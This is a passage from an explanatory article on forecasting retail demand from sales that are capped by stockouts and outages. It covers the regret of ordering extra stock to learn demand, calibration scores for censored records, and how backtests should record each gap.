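Debt depends on the costs as well as the data. If a lost sale cost 2.00 instead of 0.80, ordering would be cheaper for every p up to 77%. That covers the whole 25–75% range, so the shop would know to order without knowing demand.

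When leftover stock carries over, uncertainty about demand can be costly even if it wouldn't change the decision for any single day. Suppose the odds ratio is at most 3, so the chance of a customer on any day is between 35% and 65%. A unit costs 0.70, a lost sale costs 1, and unsold units keep at no cost. For one day, ordering is never worthwhile, because even a 65% chance of avoiding a lost sale is worth less than 0.70. Over two days, a unit bought at the start is useful if a customer comes on either day, which has a probability between 58% and 88%, so buying may be better or worse than not ordering. Never ordering can cost up to 0.1775 more than the best rule, and buying one unit at the start can cost up to 0.1225 more.

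A shop can keep this second kind of hidden demand out of future logs by storing the manager's own forecast with each order. For old logs that lack these forecasts, Chen and colleagues warn that setting the limit on the odds ratio too low can exclude the truth.

### Ordering extra in order to learn

A shop can find out how much demand it is missing by stocking more than it expects to sell on a few days. Suppose the shop in the spiral is stuck at a stock of 80 units. It stocks 130 on five randomly chosen days out of the next 50 and sells 120, 80, 120, 120 and 80. Those five days average 104, close to true average demand. If the shop instead averages sales over all 50 days as if they were demand, it gets 82.4, barely above its usual stock. There is also a 1 in 32 chance that all five test days are quiet, in which case the shop sees no demand above 80.

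In this example, the test days cost less than the ordinary ones. At a stock of 80, the shop loses 20 sales a day on average, which costs as much as 80 leftover units. At 130, it has 30 leftover units and no lost sales. A shop that already stocks close to the best amount would lose money on its test days, and would have to weigh that loss against the chance of finding that demand was higher than it thought.

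Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated how much such orders are worth when the shop assumes nothing about the shape of demand. They scaled demand to run from 0 to 1, and costs so that one leftover unit and one lost sale together cost 1. They measured *worst-case regret*, which is how far the expected cost exceeds that of the best possible order under the demand pattern that makes this gap largest. The table compares the Kaplan–Meier method with a new rule of their own, both with 50 observations. The new rule picks its order at random from the recorded sales figures and the bottom and top of the range, with probabilities chosen to keep the worst-case regret small.

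| Orders large enough to show all demand, out of 50 | Worst-case regret, Kaplan–Meier | Worst-case regret, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.010 |

One large order cuts the Kaplan–Meier method's regret by almost a quarter, and five cut it by about 60%. With five large orders, the new rule's regret is within 5.3% of the lowest that any rule could guarantee with all 50 demands visible.

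Five large orders have such an effect because the Kaplan–Meier method moves the weight of the capped days onto the few days with enough stock to record demand above the cap. In another of Kumar and Mouchtaki's calculations, a shop that stocks 0.7 on 95 days and 1 on five days gets essentially the same guarantee as one that stocks 0.9 on all 100. The first shop orders 71.5 units in total and the second orders 90.

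The large orders do little good if the shop keeps treating sales as demand. Suppose it wants to cover demand on 80% of days, so it stocks the 80th smallest of its 100 recorded sales figures. At most five of those figures can exceed 0.7, so the shop will never stock more than 0.7, whatever the five large orders showed. Kumar and Mouchtaki find that for such a shop, adding capped records to a handful of complete ones often gives a worse guarantee than using the complete records alone.

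These are guarantees against the least favourable demand pattern, and the gain for a typical product could be much smaller. The calculations also assume that a single order can cover the largest possible demand, which a real shop has to guess, and that demand on the test days is like demand on other days. The second assumption fails if managers save the large orders for days they expect to be busy, so the shop should choose the test days at random.

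Demand also changes, which can make data from old test days misleading. In *Learning When to Restart*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) designed an ordering method for capped sales that compares demand patterns in different stretches of the record and starts learning afresh when they differ. They prove that its total extra cost over T periods with S changes in demand grows roughly as √(S × T), and that no method can do substantially better in general. Over the same number of periods, four times as many changes would about double the extra cost.

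A shop that has escaped the spiral and stocks 120 still needs to place a larger order occasionally. If busy-day demand rises from 120 to 160, its sales will stay at 80 on quiet days and 120 on busy ones, so they won't show the increase.

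## How can a forecast be judged when true demand was never recorded?

Nobody records demand during an outage or after a sell-out, so many tests compare the forecast with recorded sales instead of with true demand. This can make a bad forecast look better than a good one.

Suppose customers want 100 units every day, but the till fails every fifth day. Ten test days then contain two zeros.

| Forecast | Average error against sales | Average squared error against sales |
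|---|---|---|
| 100 every day | 20 | 2,000 |
| 80 every day | 32 | 1,600 |
| 100, but 0 on outage days | 0 | 0 |

The first forecast matches true demand exactly. The third gets a perfect score because it predicts the outages, but a shop that followed it would have empty shelves once the till was fixed. On squared error, even a constant forecast of 80 scores better than the correct one.

Sell-outs cause the same problem. The bakery has an average daily demand of 100 rolls, with a standard deviation of 20, and bakes 90 every morning. Measured against recorded sales, a forecast of 90 has an average absolute error of 4 rolls and a forecast of 100 has an error of 14, so forecasting the stock level looks far better than forecasting demand. Measured against true demand, the errors are 18 and 16.

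*Accuracy Is Not Service* also recommends checking the direction of the errors, and treats a low error combined with forecasts that drift too low as a warning of stockouts. Capped sales weaken that check. For example, a forecast of 86 rolls is unbiased when compared with the bakery's sales, but it is 14 rolls below demand.

A forecast can be judged by scoring only periods with stock left, hiding known sales and trying to recover them, using a calibration score that accepts lower bounds on demand, or running a live trial.

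### Scoring only periods with stock left

Wang and colleagues scored their forecasts only in periods without stockouts. This removes the false zeros but leaves a sample of low-demand days. When the bakery has rolls left over, demand averages 77, so a correct forecast of 100 looks 23 rolls too high. Hour-by-hour scoring has a similar problem because shelves empty as the day goes on, so evenings get too little weight.

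If stock varied, weighting the days can correct the sample. Suppose the bakery bakes 90 rolls on half of its days, chosen at random, and 160 on the others. Every day with demand below 90 ends with rolls left, but only half of the busier days do. Average demand on the days with rolls left is 95. Counting each of the busier days among them twice raises the average to 100.

Medical statisticians use such weights to score predictions of survival times when some patients leave a study early. The weights fail if the bakery always bakes 90, because then there is no busy day to count twice. They also fail if stock followed demand. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025) simulated that case in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* and found that the weighted score became less reliable as the link between the limit and the outcome grew stronger. Their own score models the link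 and reduced the error by 12–16% on average across 12 datasets, but the analyst has to assume the link's form and strength.

### Hiding known demand

Researchers can also hide known sales and score how well a model restores them. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both did this, using gaps that resembled real stockouts.

A realistic test gap matches real stockouts in the level of demand as well as in shape. Suppose a product sells 10 units an hour on an ordinary afternoon and 20 in a rush, and the shelf empties only in a rush. A model that fills every missing hour with 10 has no error when tested on ordinary afternoons whose sales were hidden. But in a real four-hour stockout, it estimates 40 units when customers wanted 80.

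A better test applies a lower stock limit to the recorded sales of fully stocked days. If two such days had sales of 60 and 120 units, a limit of 80 would leave the first unchanged and remove the last 40 units from the second, as a real sell-out would. The test still leaves out the days that actually sold out.

A limit chosen by the researcher is also unrelated to any information the model lacks. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner created such a relationship in some of their test data by making the censoring depend on a feature and then withholding that feature from the model. A retailer could do the same by setting lower limits on rainy days and removing rainfall from the model's inputs. If the scores get much worse, the method is unsafe wherever stock depends on something unrecorded.

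### Calibration with sold-out days

A forecast is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. Demand should stay below the forecast's 90% quantile on nine days out of ten and below its median on half of all days.

The whole distribution can be checked at once using each day's *position*, the probability that the forecast gave to demand at or below the actual figure. In a normal forecast with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a demand of 100 has position 0.5 and a demand of 126 has position 0.9. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the positions fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The calibration error is the sum of the squared differences between the expected and actual shares.

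A sold-out day's position is known only to lie within a range, which is 0.31 to 1 if the bakery sells out at 90. *D-calibration*, from *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018), spreads the day evenly over that range. The tenth from 0.3 to 0.4 gets 0.09/0.69, or 13% of the day, and each of the six tenths above it gets 0.1/0.69, or 14.5%.

A forecast can pass this test and still be of little use. In the 2018 study, a method that gave every patient the same survival curve passed on all eight datasets.

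### Meituan's measure and its test

In work for Meituan, Ye and colleagues extended D-calibration to unplanned promotions. Sales on those days are an upper bound on what demand would have been without the promotion, so the measure spreads each observation over the quantiles of the forecast that lie below the recorded sales.

They tested it on simulated data, where they knew true demand. Each of 500 runs had 300,000 records. Demand depended on three inputs plus random noise, and the recorded values had random lower and upper limits. They trained a set of models on these records, ranked the models by their calibration against true demand, and ranked them again with each measure. *Kendall's correlation* compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs of models that both put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

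| Measure | Kendall's correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard calibration error, every reading taken as exact | −0.22 | 39% |
| D-calibration, which allows for stock caps only | 0.33 | 66% |
| Standard error on uncensored records only | 0.49 | 74% |
| Meituan's measure | 0.74 | 87% |

The standard measure did worse than tossing a coin. A correct model must give some probability to demand above the cap, which worsens its score because recorded demand never exceeds the cap.

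Meituan's measure is much better at ranking models than at showing how far apart they are. In simulations, it ranked all five training methods correctly. But it showed the best method's error as 44% lower than the runner-up's (0.086 against 0.154), when the true difference was about 1% (0.486 against 0.492). The 70% improvement it showed on Meituan's Maicai platform could be exaggerated in the same way.

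One likely reason is that the measure uses each model's own forecast to spread the sold-out days, so those days can't show whether the forecast is wrong above the cap. The 2018 study includes a warning about the extreme case, a record censored at zero, which adds a tenth of a day to every tenth of the range. A full outage is such a record. Suppose a forecast is so low that 50 ordinary days all have positions above 0.5, ten in each of the top five tenths. The calibration error is 0.10. Adding 50 outage days as "demand was at least zero" cuts it to 0.025, although the forecast is no better. The forecaster should remove full outages before scoring.

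### When the limit depends on demand

Like Meituan's training method, the measure requires stock limits to be independent of demand, given the model's inputs. In the rain example, demand is 100 on each of six dry days and 160 on each of four rainy days, when the shop has only 80 units. The rainy-day records show only that demand was at least 80. A forecast of 100 for every day therefore fits all ten records, even though it is 60 units too low on rainy days.

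*Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring* (2023) shows that even a perfect model can get a misleading score on censored data. The paper scored the model that had generated its data. As the link between the outcome and the censoring limit grew stronger, the model's scores on the censored data moved away from its scores on the full data.

Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no widely accepted score stays unbiased when the censoring limit is linked to the outcome being predicted. In their review of 92 papers on survival analysis, about 72% used scores that did not match the paper's stated aim, often without stating what they assumed about censoring. They reject the common defence that comparisons between models still hold because the bias affects all models equally. Models differ in what they assume about the limits, and a score that assumes no link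 does not reward a model for allowing for one.

A forecaster can at least report a range. If the odds ratio can be as high as 11 in the log that Chen and colleagues use, a forecast 50% probability of zero demand could be wrong by up to 25 percentage points.

### The decoupling score

Wang and colleagues' *decoupling score* can be calculated without knowing true demand. It is the correlation between time without stock and recovered demand. They calculate it for each product in each store and average the results, giving more weight to products that sell more. Their target is zero, and TimesNet came close with 0.07.

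Zero is the right target if stockouts are unrelated to demand, as when a delivery van breaks down, but not if busy days empty the shelves. Suppose a shop is open for ten hours, stocks 100 units each morning and has steady demand through the day.

| Day | Demand | Recorded sales | Share of the day without stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 4 | 125 | 100 | 20% |
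| 5 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The correlation is 0.99 for true demand. It is positive for any estimate that is at least 100 on the last two days, so recovered demand with a correlation of zero must be wrong.

Even recorded sales have a positive correlation here, 0.54, because the shop sells its full stock on busy days. Dingdong's recorded sales had a correlation of −0.57, which suggests that many of its stockouts came from small deliveries, not only from surges. The right target for the correlation then depends on the mix of causes, which nobody has measured. The target could be negative if managers stocked less on days they expected to be quiet.

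A strongly negative score shows that a model has hardly filled the gaps. SAITS scored −0.50, and in the current version of the paper its estimates were 60% below the hidden sales. (An earlier version gave 6%, and the biases of several other models also grew about tenfold between the two versions.) But a score near zero doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since random numbers unrelated to the stockouts would also score about zero. GPVAE and DLinear had nearly the same score, −0.15 and −0.16, although GPVAE's error was almost twice as large.

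To get a better target, one could impose artificial stock limits on fully stocked days and calculate the correlation using their true demand. The correlation for the recovered demand should then be close to that value.

### Live trials

A live trial uses different forecasts to place real orders and compares the results. It needs no assumption about why stock ran out, and it measures what the shop cares about, such as waste and empty shelves, but it doesn't measure demand. Meituan's trial compared leftover stock at an equal share of sold-out products, so a product that fell one unit short of demand counted the same as one that fell 50 units short. A shop could also order well from a poor forecast if a generous safety stock made up for the error.

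The bakery could measure true demand by stocking extra rolls on randomly chosen days, but it would need many such days to tell two good forecasts apart. If daily demand has a standard deviation of 20 rolls, the average over five days typically misses true average demand by 9 rolls. The bakery would need about 64 days to reduce that error to 2.5 rolls and distinguish a forecast of 95 from one of 100 with any confidence.

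### What a backtest should record about each gap

In Zhang and colleagues' record format, a sold-out day has separate entries for sales and demand. If a store sells out at three in the afternoon after 40 sales, the sales entry is 40, marked "observed", and the demand entry is "at least 40", marked "censored". The benchmark in *InvEvolve* similarly keeps the original sales alongside the censoring flag, the estimate the flag is based on, and the demand added, so another researcher can undo any of these choices.

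The vending machine's gaps would look like this, with invented details of how the owner learned about each:

| | Wednesday | Thursday | Saturday | Second Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sales | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cause | Sold out at 5 pm | Slot empty | Keypad dead | Data link failed |
| Evidence | Time of last sale | Refill note | Engineer's report | Count of bars left |
| Known from | Wednesday night | Friday morning | Monday | Next refill |
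| Demand | At least 6 | Unknown | Unknown | 4 |
| Use in the score | Lower bound | Left out | Left out | Exact |

The row for when the cause became known is easy to forget. Suppose a shop with a level of 100 and a smoothing weight of 0.3 has an outage on Thursday, and nobody logs it until Friday afternoon. The forecast for Friday, made on Thursday night, treated Thursday's zero as real demand and came out at 70. A backtest that applies the outage label from Thursday onwards would wrongly show that forecast as 100.

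The record should also include how the shop chose its stock, since the censored scores depend on that choice. For a filled gap, it should give the date of the last reading used in the fill.

Finally, forecasts for the days just after each gap need to be scored separately, because the treatments differ most there. Leaving five outage zeros in the running example makes later forecasts too low by a total of 277 units. Averaged over a year, that is 0.8 units a day, which would be hard to notice next to an ordinary daily error of about 8.
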